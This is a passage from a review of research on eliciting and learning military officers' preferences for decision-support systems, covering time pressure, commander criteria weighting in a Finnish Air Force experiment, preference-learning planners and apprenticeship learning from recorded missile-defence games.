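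An imposed deadline undermines these methods because hurried people settle for less evidence. With a threshold of 1, an indifferent person takes three times as long on average as a person for whom d is 3. Halving the threshold lowers the ratio to 1.7, so response times separate strong preferences from weak ones less well. The method of Li and colleagues also estimates d divided by a, which doubles when the threshold is halved. Pooling hurried answers with careful ones may therefore make an officer's preferences look twice as strong when the officer is in a hurry. A strict cut-off makes this worse, because the slow answers that would have revealed a close call all arrive at the deadline or not at all. These effects follow from the model's equations, and measuring their size would require an experiment with real deadlines.

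Response times can be hard to use even without a deadline. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks response times only against others from similar conditions, such as the same person's. With simulated response times, it matched the performance of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. It did poorly with real response times from 227 crowdworkers comparing texts, possibly because the workers also had to write justifications and give other ratings. A system for officers would need to compare response times from the same officer at the same degree of urgency.

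Kaufmann and colleagues also tried asking the workers whether each preference was slight or clear. This raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and suggests that asking officers how much better their chosen plan is may not help much either. Using agreement among the workers to estimate the strength of each preference raised accuracy by 3 points. Agreement is a riskier guide among officers, because officers who split evenly can have strong and opposite priorities.

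### What hurried answers cost

Klein and colleagues summarise a few early experiments on time pressure. Howell found in 1984 that it made people less able to apply their own decision rules. In the same year, Zakay and Wooler found that training in a systematic decision method helped people who had enough time, but found no benefit when time was short. These findings suggest that time pressure makes choices less consistent, but they don't give an error rate for officers or show whether pressure makes people take more risks or fewer.

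The cost of inconsistency can be calculated for any assumed error rate. If an operator picks the worse option in a share e of comparisons, each answer carries at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of information about which option is better. A perfect answer carries one bit and a coin toss carries none. Suppose officers make errors in 15% of comparisons when calm and 35% when rushed. A calm answer then carries about 0.39 bits and a rushed one about 0.07, so the system needs roughly six times as many rushed answers. Repeating one question gives a similar result. For the majority answer to be right 95% of the time, the system needs five calm answers or nearly 30 rushed ones. Both calculations assume that the errors are independent.

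In the diffusion model, the threshold has to fall by almost two thirds for the error rate to rise from 15% to 35%, which also makes each decision about 6.5 times faster. Rushed answers are therefore about as informative as careful ones per second of deliberation. But officers also have to read the plans. If reading takes two minutes and a careful decision takes another minute, a rushed decision takes nine seconds after the same reading, and the careful answers yield about four times as much information per minute of the officer's time.

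Collecting more answers under pressure does not correct a systematic shift in an officer's choices. Suppose an officer chooses the faster of two plans over the safer one 40% of the time when calm but 65% of the time under pressure. Ten answers given under pressure estimate the 65% figure with a standard error of 15 percentage points, and a thousand reduce that error to 1.5 points. The extra data make the system more confident that the officer prefers speed, even though the same officer usually chooses the safer plan when calm.

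Designers can detect some of these shifts by giving officers the same pairs in both conditions. In the Bradley-Terry model, a lower β makes choices noisier, which moves each choice probability towards 50% but never past it. A change from 40% to 65% therefore can't come from noise alone. It may still have happened because a rushed officer missed the minefield on the faster route, so designers should also ask what the officer expected.

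### Asking before, during or after the action

Asking officers for their preferences before an operation gives them time to think and to set criteria weights, but they are answering about a situation they aren't in. Biggs and Anderson point out that scenario tests restrict people to the answers on offer, which may not include what they would do, and that short scenarios may not be immersive enough for skills to carry over to stressful conditions. Preferences given in advance may also fail to carry over.

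Asking officers questions during the action takes their attention away from the task. Hutchins and colleagues describe officers tracking several contacts at once, each with up to a dozen pieces of changing data, which is easily more than people can hold in memory. A system can avoid interrupting officers by learning from their recorded actions. But if the system also recommended those actions, officers may have accepted them only because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

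Officers asked about a decision afterwards can explain it, but by then they know how it turned out. To address this problem in the Finnish Air Force, Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (*Improving pilots' tactical decisions in air combat training*, 2024) taught instructors to review a computer replay of each mission with the trainee, stop at important decisions, and compare what the trainee had believed with what was actually happening. A good result counted as good if it was based on correct knowledge, and as lucky if it was based on a false belief. A bad result could count as unlucky if the trainee's knowledge had been sound. Trainees taught this way understood the situation better and performed better overall than a control group, but the groups came from consecutive courses, so other differences between them may have contributed.

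A system that learned only from results would reward pilots for good luck and penalise them for bad luck. Questioning officers during a replay helps avoid this, especially if they answer before the replay shows the outcome, though those who took part will remember how it ended. The most practical approach is probably to record choices and screen contents during the action, then ask officers about a few important decisions soon afterwards.

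### Whether to learn the calm or the pressed judgment

An officer may give one answer at a desk and another in the operations room, and it is unclear which the system should learn. Biggs and Anderson describe a continuing dispute over why experienced people's quick choices depart from what a rational calculation would recommend. Some researchers attribute these choices to limited mental capacity, some to intuitive biases, and others see them as a sensible adaptation to uncertainty. Little research directly compares how well the strategies perform.

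The argument for trusting judgments made under pressure is that real decisions draw on experience that a questionnaire doesn't capture. Klein argues that where a task has no right answer, researchers should treat experts' own strategies as the standard, and that people forced to use unnatural methods become confused or reject the help. An officer who chooses a simpler plan under fire may know that a tired company couldn't carry out the clever one. Klein adds that when two options are nearly equal, the choice between them usually doesn't matter. Many reversals under pressure may therefore be harmless.

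The Navy programme's findings support trusting the calm judgment over the one made under pressure, because an officer who can't let go of a first impression or has confused two tracks isn't expressing a preference that anyone would want to preserve. Some reversals also involve choices that aren't close calls. If pressure changes how many civilian deaths an officer will accept to destroy a target, the difference matters a great deal.

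The system can avoid much of this conflict by learning different things from each setting. Officers in action know which cues matter and what their people can still do, so their decisions are good evidence about both. Calm answers are better evidence of the relative value of time, equipment and lives, provided the officer has realistic options to consider, because a missile alert gives an officer no new information about what a life is worth. The system would then treat the tired company's limits as a fact about feasibility rather than as evidence that the officer places a low value on success.

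Which decisions a system should learn from also depends on its purpose. Software that predicts what an officer will do in the next ten seconds should learn from decisions made under time pressure, including mistakes, while software that recommends what to do should aim for choices the officer would still endorse later. A designer could show officers the answers they gave when calm and when under pressure and ask which one to keep, but the officers would be calm when they chose, which may bias the test towards the calm answer.

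## Experiments in which commanders state their priorities

In a Finnish Air Force experiment, commanders set weights for the decision criteria before an operation, when they could judge calmly, and the staff planned with those weights. Other researchers have built systems that ask operators to compare options, choosing each question based on earlier answers, but they have tested these systems mostly on simulated operators.

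### Sending weights down the chain of command

*Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2026) proposes that commanders attach criteria weights to their written intent, so that every level compares plans using the same numbers. The proposal addresses a problem that the US Army battalions also had. Each level interprets the commander's intent for the level below, often with no time to check back. Subordinates can explain an order back to their superior before acting on it, but doing this at every level may take too long, and small misreadings can still add up.

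In the Finnish system, an air operations centre drafts possible plans from the commander's intent, a control and reporting centre picks one and adds detail, and the fighter squadrons carry it out. Two officers whose duties included commanding air operations, Commander A and Commander B, each stated an intent for two separate operations. In each operation, four flights of four fighters had to protect a ground target from an enemy with 50% more aircraft.

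The researchers shortlisted ten objectives and, after interviewing the commanders and other experts, kept three: losing few aircraft, destroying enemy aircraft and firing few missiles. Each plan specified how close the fighters could get to the enemy, the range at which they would fire missiles, and the distance between flights. Combining these choices gave 2,041 candidate plans.

The software compared the plans with an additive value model:

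V(plan) = w₁ × survival score + w₂ × enemy-loss score + w₃ × missile-economy score

In such a model, a good result on one criterion makes up for a poor result on another at a fixed rate, so the model can't represent a commander who cares about saving missiles only when stocks run low.

To score the plans, five experts, each with more than ten years in air warfare, devised rules that ranked all 2,041 plans on each criterion, based on the number of missiles fired and the launch ranges. The researchers then converted the ranks linearly to scores. If the best plan scores 1 and the worst 0, the plan in 409th place scores 0.8, whether it would lose one more aircraft than the best plan or five more. So even if a commander chooses a weight while thinking about aircraft, the model applies it to ranks. Virtanen and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring is open to challenge, but call it practical.

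### Five ways of asking for the same weights

Each commander set the weights by five methods. In SMARTER, the commander only ranks the criteria by importance, and a formula turns the ranks into weights. With three criteria, the first gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61, the second (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.28 and the third (1/3)/3 = 0.11. These are the averages of all the sets of weights that fit that order. In Direct weighting, the commander states the weights. In Swing weighting, the commander imagines a plan that is as bad as possible on every criterion, decides which criterion to raise from worst to best first, and rates the other improvements against that one. In SMART, the commander usually gives the least important criterion 10 points and scores the others upwards from there. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the commander judges how many times more important one criterion is than another,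 usually on a scale that stops at nine.

These are the weights that Virtanen and colleagues report for the first operation:

| Method | A: survival | A: enemy losses | A: missiles | B: survival | B: enemy losses | B: missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMARTER | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Direct | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Swing | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
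| SMART | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| AHP | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Commander A's weight on survival ranged from 0.47 under Swing to 0.78 under AHP, and Commander B's ranged from 0.44 to 0.79. Under any one method, the two commanders' survival weights differed by at most 0.12, so this weight depended more on the method than on the commander. Survival was about twice as important as saving missiles under A's Swing weights and nearly ten times as important under A's AHP weights.

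Some of this variation may be ordinary inconsistency. The commanders had no practice and used each method only once per operation, so nobody knows how much A's Swing weights would have changed if A had repeated the exercise the next day. Virtanen and colleagues suspect that B may have made a mistake in applying SMART and AHP.

The order of the criteria was more stable. In the first operation, A ranked enemy losses above saving missiles under all five methods, and B always did the reverse. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because the commanders entered all five sets of answers in the same spreadsheet and could have made them consistent. In the second operation, B kept the same order, but A switched and ranked saving missiles above enemy losses. A system that had treated A's first set of weights as permanent would have used the wrong order in the second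 operation.

The commanders found SMARTER easiest but knew that it captured the least about how much more one criterion mattered than another. They thought Direct and Swing expressed their preferences best, and they considered AHP impractical. That is a concern for designers who rely on AHP. *Fuzzy AHP Model for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Ambtman), for example, combines it with fuzzy logic to allow for uncertainty in the judgments. Two commanders' opinions can't settle whether AHP is impractical, but officers may answer carelessly if they dislike a method.

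### When the choice of method changes the plan

An invented example shows how these differences could matter. Suppose an aggressive plan scores 0.70 on survival, 0.90 on enemy losses and 0.20 on missile economy, and a cautious plan scores 0.75, 0.40 and 0.80. With the SMARTER weights for the first operation, the totals are:

- Commander A: 0.701 for the aggressive plan and 0.658 for the cautious one.
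- Commander B: 0.582 for the aggressive plan and 0.726 for the cautious one.

The commanders give survival the same weight but choose different plans because they disagree about the two less important criteria. Averaging their weights would select the cautious plan and hide A's objection.

A's choice also depends on the method. The Direct and SMART weights favour the aggressive plan too, by 0.005 and about 0.01, but the Swing and AHP weights each favour the cautious plan by about 0.02. Swing gives missile economy enough weight to reverse the choice, while AHP gives survival so much weight that the cautious plan's small advantage on that criterion counts for more. A ranked the criteria in the same order every time, so a designer who checked only the order would miss the reversal. B's weights select the cautious plan under all five methods.

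The method seems to have mattered less in the experiment itself. For Commander B's second operation, all five sets of weights put the same plan first, with all four flights firing at long range. Each of the next four plans had one flight fire at medium range and the other three at long range. The researchers also varied the weights within small intervals and didn't consider the resulting changes in the best plans critical. Rough weights are good enough when one plan does well on the criterion that dominates under every method. They are riskier when the leading plans have different strengths, which is when a staff most needs to know what the commander wants.

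### How the simulated operations turned out

Two groups of air force staff officers planned each operation, one from the written intent alone and the other with the weights and the software as well. Experienced flight leaders and controllers then carried out the plans in an air force training simulator, which paused every 30 seconds so that the flight leaders could decide what to do next. The enemy followed the same rules each time.

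The commanders watched recordings of the two versions side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each matched their intent. All eight runs protected the ground target. The results reported by Virtanen and colleagues were:

| Commander and operation | Planned with weights | Own losses | Enemy losses | Missiles fired | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | No | 2 | 8 | 13 | 2 |
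| A, first | Yes | 1 | 24 | 28 | 4 |
| B, first | No | 2 | 21 | 38 | 3 |
| B, first | Yes | 0 | 12 | 18 | 5 |
| A, second | No | 3 | 24 | 36 | 2 |
| A, second | Yes | 0 | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| B, second | No | 1 | 7 | 18 | 2 |
| B, second | Yes | 0 | 12 | 18 | 5 |

In both operations, both commanders preferred the version planned with weights. Across the four runs with weights, the defenders lost one aircraft instead of eight and fired 82 missiles instead of 105. They destroyed 60 enemy aircraft with or without weights.

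The order of the weights may also have affected how the operations were flown. A's first operation was the only one in which the commander ranked enemy losses above missiles, and the plan made with those weights destroyed twice as many aircraft as each of the other three and used more missiles. The other three had identical results, possibly because the staff chose much the same plan each time.

The evidence that the weights caused the improvement is weaker. Each plan ran only once, and the officers who planned with weights may have been better planners. They also had software containing five experts' assessments of 2,041 plans, which could have helped them regardless of the weights. Giving the other staff the same software with equal weights, or with the other commander's weights, would have separated the effect of the weights from that of the software.

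The ratings don't settle the question either. The version planned with weights lost fewer aircraft in every pair, and both commanders had put survival first, so they may have rated the versions by their losses without considering the finer points of their intent.

The commanders' explanations fit their weights poorly. A said he had looked at own losses and unnecessary missile launches, although he had ranked missiles last in the first operation. B said he had emphasised enemy losses and own losses, although he had ranked enemy losses last in both operations. B also gave a rating of 5 to a run that destroyed 12 enemy aircraft and 3 to a run that destroyed 21 but used more than twice as many missiles. These ratings are consistent with his weights but not with his explanation, so a system that collected all three from B would have to decide which to rely on.

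Virtanen and colleagues present the experiment as exploratory, but it shows that commanders and staff could fit weights into their normal planning with only small adjustments. Preparation took much more work because experts had to choose the criteria and assess the plans.

### Teaching an old planner new priorities

The Finnish commanders had to express their priorities as numbers. A US project called LEAP (Learning Expertise from Air-Mission Planners) instead tried to learn operators' priorities by asking them a few questions. *Nudging Automated Planners with Learned User Preferences*, by Yaman, Eskridge and colleagues, describes the 2024 version, which works with an existing program that schedules military cargo flights. The program finds workable routes, but operators can't easily tell it what they consider a good route.

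LEAP asks two kinds of questions. An indirect query shows the expert several plans and asks which is better. A direct query asks for a piece of knowledge outright, such as how long a delay is acceptable. In one example, the scheduler offers four ways to take cargo from Norfolk, Virginia, to Djibouti:

| Plan | Hours late | Crew | Quality of rest stops | Flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Augmented | Reasonable | 41 |
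| 2 | 2 | Augmented | Preferred | 42 |
| 3 | 0 | Augmented | Reasonable | 43 |
| 4 | 4 | Basic | Undesirable | 44 |

An augmented crew can fly for longer without stopping. LEAP first assumed that experts rank these features in strict order and look at the second only if plans tie on the first. An expert who cares most about punctuality picks plan 3, one who wants the best rest stops picks plan 2, one who wants the fewest flying hours picks plan 1, and one who wants to use a basic crew picks plan 4. A single choice can therefore rule out many rankings. An expert who picks plan 3, for example, must rank lateness first, or second after a preference for an augmented crew.

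The learning procedure first treats all features as equally important. For each recorded choice, the most important features that differ between the two plans each count as a vote for one of them. If the wrong plan wins the vote, the procedure demotes the features that favored it, and it repeats this until the order stops changing. Yaman and colleagues guarantee that it will settle on a correct order only if the answers contain no errors or ties, and they assume that the experts are consistent. Time pressure might cause errors, in which case the guarantee would no longer hold.

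Experts also objected that the strict order did not allow exceptions. An expert might care more about flight time than lateness, but not want to delay cargo by more than a day to save less than half an hour in the air. LEAP therefore lets experts rearrange its ranked list of plans and learns from these exceptions when to ignore the most important feature. The researchers ask experts for the exact cut-off directly, because they expected that finding it through a series of comparisons would frustrate people who already had a number in mind. The exceptions can create circular preferences, which LEAP resolves by counting how many other plans each plan beats.

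To make the scheduler act on the preferences without rewriting its code, the researchers changed its inputs and settings. For example, LEAP makes lateness matter more by adding a landing deadline. If no plan can meet the deadline, LEAP relaxes it six hours at a time.

Automated tests covered five missions and every possible order of the four features. The adjusted scheduler produced the top-ranked plan in three missions. In the other two, alternatives were so limited that it found different plans only when flight time came first. The researchers supplied the preference order and used the same order to judge the plans, so the tests show that LEAP can steer an old scheduler towards known priorities, but not how accurately it learns them from an officer. The paper says that experts also evaluated plans in person, but reports only the automated results.

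### Choosing the next question

A system that can ask only a few questions should ask the ones it expects to learn the most from. Suppose it has narrowed an officer's priorities to eight sets of weights, all equally plausible. If seven of them rank plan X above plan Y, the officer will probably pick X, which eliminates only one set, and the question provides 0.54 bits of information on average. If four sets rank each plan first, either answer eliminates half of them and provides one bit, so three such questions can identify the right set.

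This assumes the officer makes no mistakes. If calm answers are wrong 15% of the time, as assumed earlier, the lopsided question yields only 0.18 bits, less than half as much as the even split, and the system can no longer rule anything out after one answer.

*Integrating operators' preferences into decisions of unmanned aerial vehicles* (Khannoussi, Olteanu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for drones that decide autonomously whether to continue, circle, skip a waypoint or return to base. Before the flight, the operator compares pairs of actions that differ in risk, energy use and progress on the mission. From these comparisons, the system learns what counts as good or insufficient on each criterion and how much weight each criterion has. It can then explain a decision, for example by reporting that the chosen action was not insufficient on any criterion.

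For each new question, the method looks for two actions that its current model can't separate, or can separate only at the last step. In tests with three criteria, it needed about 48 questions to reach a rank correlation of 0.9 with the operator's true ranking, against 72 when it chose them at random. A correlation of 0.9 means that about 95% of pairs are in the right order. If each comparison took three minutes, as in the earlier example of careful answers, 48 would take nearly two and a half hours.

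The operators in those tests were randomly generated preference models that never made mistakes. Real operators could make this way of choosing questions less efficient, because a tie in the model has two possible causes. The system may have too little information about what the operator wants, in which case a question is useful, or the operator may be nearly indifferent, in which case it wastes time. Khannoussi and colleagues also flew a simulated Watchkeeper, a military surveillance drone, using the preferences of two invented operators. The drone circled back for every missed photograph when mission progress had a weight of 0.7, but skipped some when all four criteria counted equally. They left tests with real operators for later.

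A newer method chooses questions by measuring how much several models disagree. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) fit 25 sets of weights to the same answers from different starting points. If the 25 sets give a plan very different scores, the system can learn from asking about it. The method also favours plans with high average scores, so that officers don't spend time on questions about poor plans. When the researchers chose questions by uncertainty alone on a computer-configuration task, the final solution fell short of the best one by 8.0% on average, compared with 2.2% when they also considered quality.

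On a routing task with ten stops and five objectives, the method needed about 20 questions to get within 10% of the best solution, while an earlier method needed 66. It also picks each question in a fraction of a second, because it prepares a pool of 10,000 candidate solutions in advance. This would suit a headquarters that has time to prepare before an operation but very little time during it. The test used 20 simulated decision-makers, whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry model that the method uses for learning. Real people's errors may fit that model less well.

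The planner in *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) asks an expert for advice only when it is uncertain which option is best. It breaks a task into smaller tasks, estimates how promising each way of doing so is, and converts the estimates into probabilities. It asks when the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, exceeds 0.5. With two options and natural logarithms, that means asking whenever the favourite has less than about an 80% chance. Across 12 standard planning problems, advice given in response to these questions changed the planner's decision in 87% of the cases where it applied, compared with 77% for advice given in advance. The researchers acted as the expert, and their advice concerned how to find a short plan quickly. An officer's view on how many aircraft to risk is a different kind of information, and a planner may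 be very confident about its next step without having that information.

### Priorities that nobody listed beforehand

All these systems ask about criteria that a designer has already chosen. If the Finnish commanders had wanted to keep one flight in reserve for a second attack, they couldn't have expressed that through weights on survival, enemy losses and missiles, and better questions about those three criteria wouldn't have revealed it.

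*Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system that directs a search-and-rescue drone and lets operators add their own features. Operators can draw an area on the map, refer to it in phrases such as "north of the neighborhood", mark places to visit or avoid, and say which features matter most. The software combines this input with data on trails and tree cover to estimate the value of searching each part of the map, and it allows for mistakes by the operator.

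Ten public safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, tried the method on a search covering 39 square kilometres of wilderness. Its estimates matched the experts' priorities at least as well as those from inverse reinforcement learning, with about a tenth of the data and computing time. This is better evidence than a simulated operator can provide, but it comes from search and rescue rather than military operations. A commander could use the same kind of interface to mark a valley to watch or a village to avoid, but would still have to specify how many aircraft losses to accept in order to avoid the village.

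## Learning from recorded decisions in ship missile defence

Crews under missile attack have no time to mark up a map or answer questions, so a system that helps them has to learn from recorded decisions. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) developed a method for this and tested it on recordings of people defending a ship in a training game. They called it apprenticeship scheduling because the program learns by observing an expert, as an apprentice would.

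### Turning one decision into training examples

Suppose a heat-seeking missile is approaching and the officer can launch one of three decoys. In this invented example, the software describes each decoy by three features:

| Decoy | Diverts this missile | Draws another missile onto the ship | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flare | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Radar decoy | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Drone | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

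The officer launches the flare. The program subtracts the radar decoy's features from the flare's, which gives (1, 0, 50), and labels the result 1, for "preferred". It also subtracts the flare's features from the decoy's, which gives (−1, 0, −50), and labels that 0. Doing the same for the flare and the drone gives (0, −1, −900) with label 1 and (0, 1, 900) with label 0, so one decision produces four training examples. The program doesn't compare the radar decoy with the drone, because the officer's choice doesn't show which of those two is better.

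Some features, such as the number of missiles in the air, describe the whole situation. They are the same for every decoy and would cancel out in the subtraction, so the program includes them in each example unchanged.

A classifier then learns to predict, for any two actions, how likely the expert is to prefer the first. In a new situation, the program adds up the probabilities that the expert would prefer each action to each of the others, and picks the action with the highest total. A second classifier, trained on moments when the expert acted or waited, determines whether the program takes that action now or does nothing.

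Adding up the probabilities can give odd results, as Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge. If the classifier gives the flare a 55% chance of being preferred to each of the other two decoys, the flare's total is 1.10. If the drone has a 45% chance against the flare but 90% against the radar decoy, its total is 1.35, and the program launches the drone even though it predicts that the expert would prefer the flare. The classifier can also make circular predictions, such as that the expert would prefer the flare to the drone, the drone to the radar decoy, and the radar decoy to the flare.

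Apprenticeship scheduling gets its comparisons from the log, so the officer answers no questions. An earlier scheduling assistant, PTIME, relied on extensive questionnaires about how people liked to arrange their meetings, and Gombolay and colleagues report that after about a decade of work its users accepted only 60% of its suggestions. To do without questionnaires, apprenticeship scheduling assumes that the expert preferred the chosen action to every available alternative, which is doubtful for experts who act on the first workable option.

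### Sixteen winning games

The game, Strike Group Defender, has five types of decoy and ten types of threat. Players gain 10,000 points for neutralising a missile and lose 5,000 when one hits. They lose between 25 and 1,000 points for each decoy they use. They also gain a few points for each second a missile homes in on a decoy, and lose a few for each second it homes in on the ship. The 35 players were staff or contractors at a federally funded research centre, and their backgrounds ranged from general knowledge of missile defence to professional experience or training in it. They played 311 games across 45 scenarios.

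In 16 of the scenarios, at least one player had saved the ship from every missile. Gombolay and colleagues took one such game from each, trained the program on 15 of them, had it play the scenario left out, and repeated this until it had played all 16. Under this procedure, called leave-one-out validation, the program never plays a scenario it has trained on. The program averaged 87,540 points, compared with 74,728 for the human players, and beat the human average in 12 of the 16 scenarios.

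The paper overstates how unlikely this result would be by chance. If the program and the average player were evenly matched, the probability of 12 or more wins in 16 would be 2,517/65,536, or about 0.038. Gombolay and colleagues report p < 0.011. The probability of 13 or more wins is 697/65,536, or 0.0106, so they probably left out the observed result of exactly 12 wins. The corrected figure is still below their threshold of 0.05 in a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give 0.077. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the program's true win rate runs from about 48% to 93%.

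The program was compared with the average human score, which covers 162 games by 27 people, including games in which missiles hit the ship. The program learned only from games in which none did, and copying good players should be enough to beat a group that includes poor ones. A comparison with the best player in each scenario would have been a harder test. The program's average lead of 12,812 points is also less than the 15,000-point difference between diverting one missile and being hit by it.

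The program's features also included whether a decoy would distract a given missile, leave it unaffected or lure it into the ship, which a real crew wouldn't be told. Much of an officer's skill in combat is judging this from uncertain information about the missile.

The scoring rules left little room for differing priorities. Ignoring the small per-second terms, a player who wants a high score should launch even the decoy with the largest point penalty if it raises the chance of diverting a missile by more than 1,000/15,000, or about 7 percentage points. A captain with three decoys left and a month at sea might want a much larger increase before launching one. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn skill from a few recordings, but it hardly tests whether a program can learn how one officer's priorities differ from another's.

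### Random mistakes and repeated ones

To test how many mistakes the method could tolerate, Gombolay and colleagues built an artificial expert that assigned 20 tasks to two workers. It followed one of three rules, depending on whether travel, shared equipment or deadlines were the main bottleneck. They then made it choose a wrong task at random in up to 20% of its decisions. The learning program picked the right task, and recognised when to wait, at least 90% of the time on average after seeing either five perfect schedules or 15 schedules in which 20% of the decisions were wrong. With five of the flawed schedules, it picked the right task 82% of the time.

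Gombolay and colleagues argue that random mistakes are a harsh test, because a person who errs is more likely to choose the second- or third-best task than an absurd one. This is reasonable for slips, but it doesn't address mistakes that most officers share, such as clinging to a first assessment. The program would learn those as correct responses, because they don't average out as random mistakes do.

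### Giving an exact search a head start

Software can also calculate the best possible defence, given a scoring rule and a full list of incoming missiles, but this takes time. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which proposes assigning interceptors with a large language model, notes that the problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every large case of such a problem quickly. The usual exact approach divides the possible solutions into groups, calculates a limit on how well any solution in a group could score, and discards the group if a solution already found beats that limit. Starting with a good solution lets the software discard more groups early.

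Gombolay and colleagues used the apprentice program to supply this first solution. They added a check that rejects impossible or suicidal actions, such as launching a decoy that would steer a missile into the ship. After training on a scenario with ten missiles, the combined system found the best solution 4.6 times faster than exact optimisation alone for ten missiles, 7.9 times for 15 and 9.5 times for 20.

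The gain depends on how good the first solution is. In the artificial scheduling problems, when deadlines were the main bottleneck, the head start saved time only if the first schedule was within about 12% to 14% of the best one. When travel was the bottleneck, the first schedule could be 34% to 88% worse than the best and still save time. Missile defence involves many deadlines, so it may also need a first solution close to the best one.

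Under this arrangement, the experts' mistakes don't affect the result, because a poor demonstration slows the search but doesn't change which solution counts as best. Their preferences don't affect it either, because the scoring rule alone determines what the system recommends. A designer has to write that rule or learn it some other way.

### What losing games could add

Keeping only successful games filters out many bad decisions with little effort, but it treats everything a winner did as correct. A player may have launched a useless decoy and been saved by the next one. The instructors in the Finnish Air Force study separated good decisions from lucky ones by asking trainees what they had believed at the time, which a game log doesn't record.

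The program also learns little from winning games about which mistakes are serious. The actions the player passed over are all labelled 0, whether they would have wasted 50 points or sunk the ship, whereas a losing game can show the difference. Winners seldom get into the kind of trouble a program will get into after its own mistakes, so their games provide few examples of how to recover.

One remedy is a procedure called DAgger, in which the program acts and an expert says what it should do in the situations that result. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) applies an adaptive version to assigning patients to physicians. If the expert is another piece of software, it can answer thousands of these requests, but an officer can't, and asking officers at all gives up the main advantage of learning from logs.

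*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use losses without asking for more answers. The system learns a reward function from people playing capture-the-flag with boats, where the players choose broad actions such as "attack" or "defend". It first trains a program to imitate the players, then makes the program act more and more randomly, which produces games of declining quality. It ranks the less random of two games as better, and discards the pair if the score or the result contradicts this. It then fits a reward function to these rankings, with the end of a won game worth more than any starting position and the end of a lost game worth less.

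Crowley and colleagues report that this method significantly outperformed earlier ones in simulation, and they tried the resulting tactics on unmanned boats on the Charles River in Boston. The method suits tasks where everyone agrees what counts as losing. A commander who saves the ship but uses up every decoy has won by one standard but may have lost by another, so somebody has to choose the standard before the software can sort the games.

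### Reasons missing from the log

A second experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, in a simulated maternity ward, shows how a good record of choices can still lack the reasons for them. Seven nurses who normally managed the ward's beds and staff made more than 3,000 decisions in the simulation. The program learned from these decisions and then advised 15 other nurses, sometimes giving its highest-ranked recommendation and sometimes a deliberately poor one. The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations and rejected 112 of 127 poor ones (88% in each case), so they weren't simply approving every recommendation. However, some of the poor recommendations were easy to reject because they were impossible to carry out.

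Some of the good advice was rejected because the program lacked a relevant feature. One room had cardiac monitoring equipment, which nurses wanted for patients with heart conditions. Nobody had told the researchers about it, so the program did not account for the equipment and sometimes recommended other rooms for these patients. More recordings of the same kind would have repeated the pattern without explaining it. Gombolay and colleagues rely on experts to list the relevant features in advance, citing evidence that experts are good at naming what they consider but worse at describing how they weigh it. This case suggests that experts also leave things out, perhaps because they are too obvious to mention.

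A ship's log could have a similar gap. If officers hold back a drone because its launcher is unreliable, and the log records only missiles and decoys, the program will keep avoiding drones after someone repairs the launcher. Gombolay and colleagues suggest asking experts about missing features.

### Separate models or one shared model

The missile-defence program learned from different people's decisions as if one person had made them all. This is risky when people solve the same problem in different ways. Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, give the example of drivers teaching a car to overtake. Some pass on the left and others on the right, and a program that averages their actions drives into the vehicle ahead.

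The simplest solution is to give each person a separate model. *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) turned flight simulator logs into decision trees that could fly the plane along a set flight plan. Pilots flew the same plan differently, so the researchers built a model for each pilot, as Gombolay and colleagues recount. This works when everyone has produced plenty of data. But an officer with two recorded engagements would give a model almost nothing to learn from, and the model would have to relearn facts that every officer knows, such as that flares don't distract radar-guided missiles.

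Paleja and colleagues instead train one model for everybody and add a short list of numbers for each person. The shared part learns what people have in common, while the personal numbers shift its decisions towards one person's habits. Everyone starts with the same numbers, which are adjusted as the rest of the model trains. A second network is trained to predict the personal numbers from the decisions, which helps keep the model's decisions dependent on them. For a new person, the model starts with the average of the numbers learned in training and updates them after each decision, while the shared part stays fixed. An officer taking over a watch could therefore get a usable model quickly.

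On an artificial scheduling problem with varied schedulers, this method predicted 96% of decisions correctly, compared with 46% for the method of Gombolay and colleagues. The gap is partly due to the test's design, because each simulated scheduler had randomly generated priorities that a model without personal numbers could not represent. A taxi-driving task based on 70 strategies collected from people gives a better idea of the benefit. On that task, the personalised model was right 88% of the time and the older method 76%. Neither test involved missiles or time pressure.

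Paleja and colleagues can also convert the model into an ordinary decision tree, which 20 university students found easier to follow than a neural network. The conversion would help an officer check what the system had learned, but it reduced accuracy on the taxi task to 78%, removing most of the gain from personalisation. An ordinary tree trained with the personal numbers as extra inputs kept accuracy at 88% on that task but did badly on the scheduling problem.

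### Style or skill

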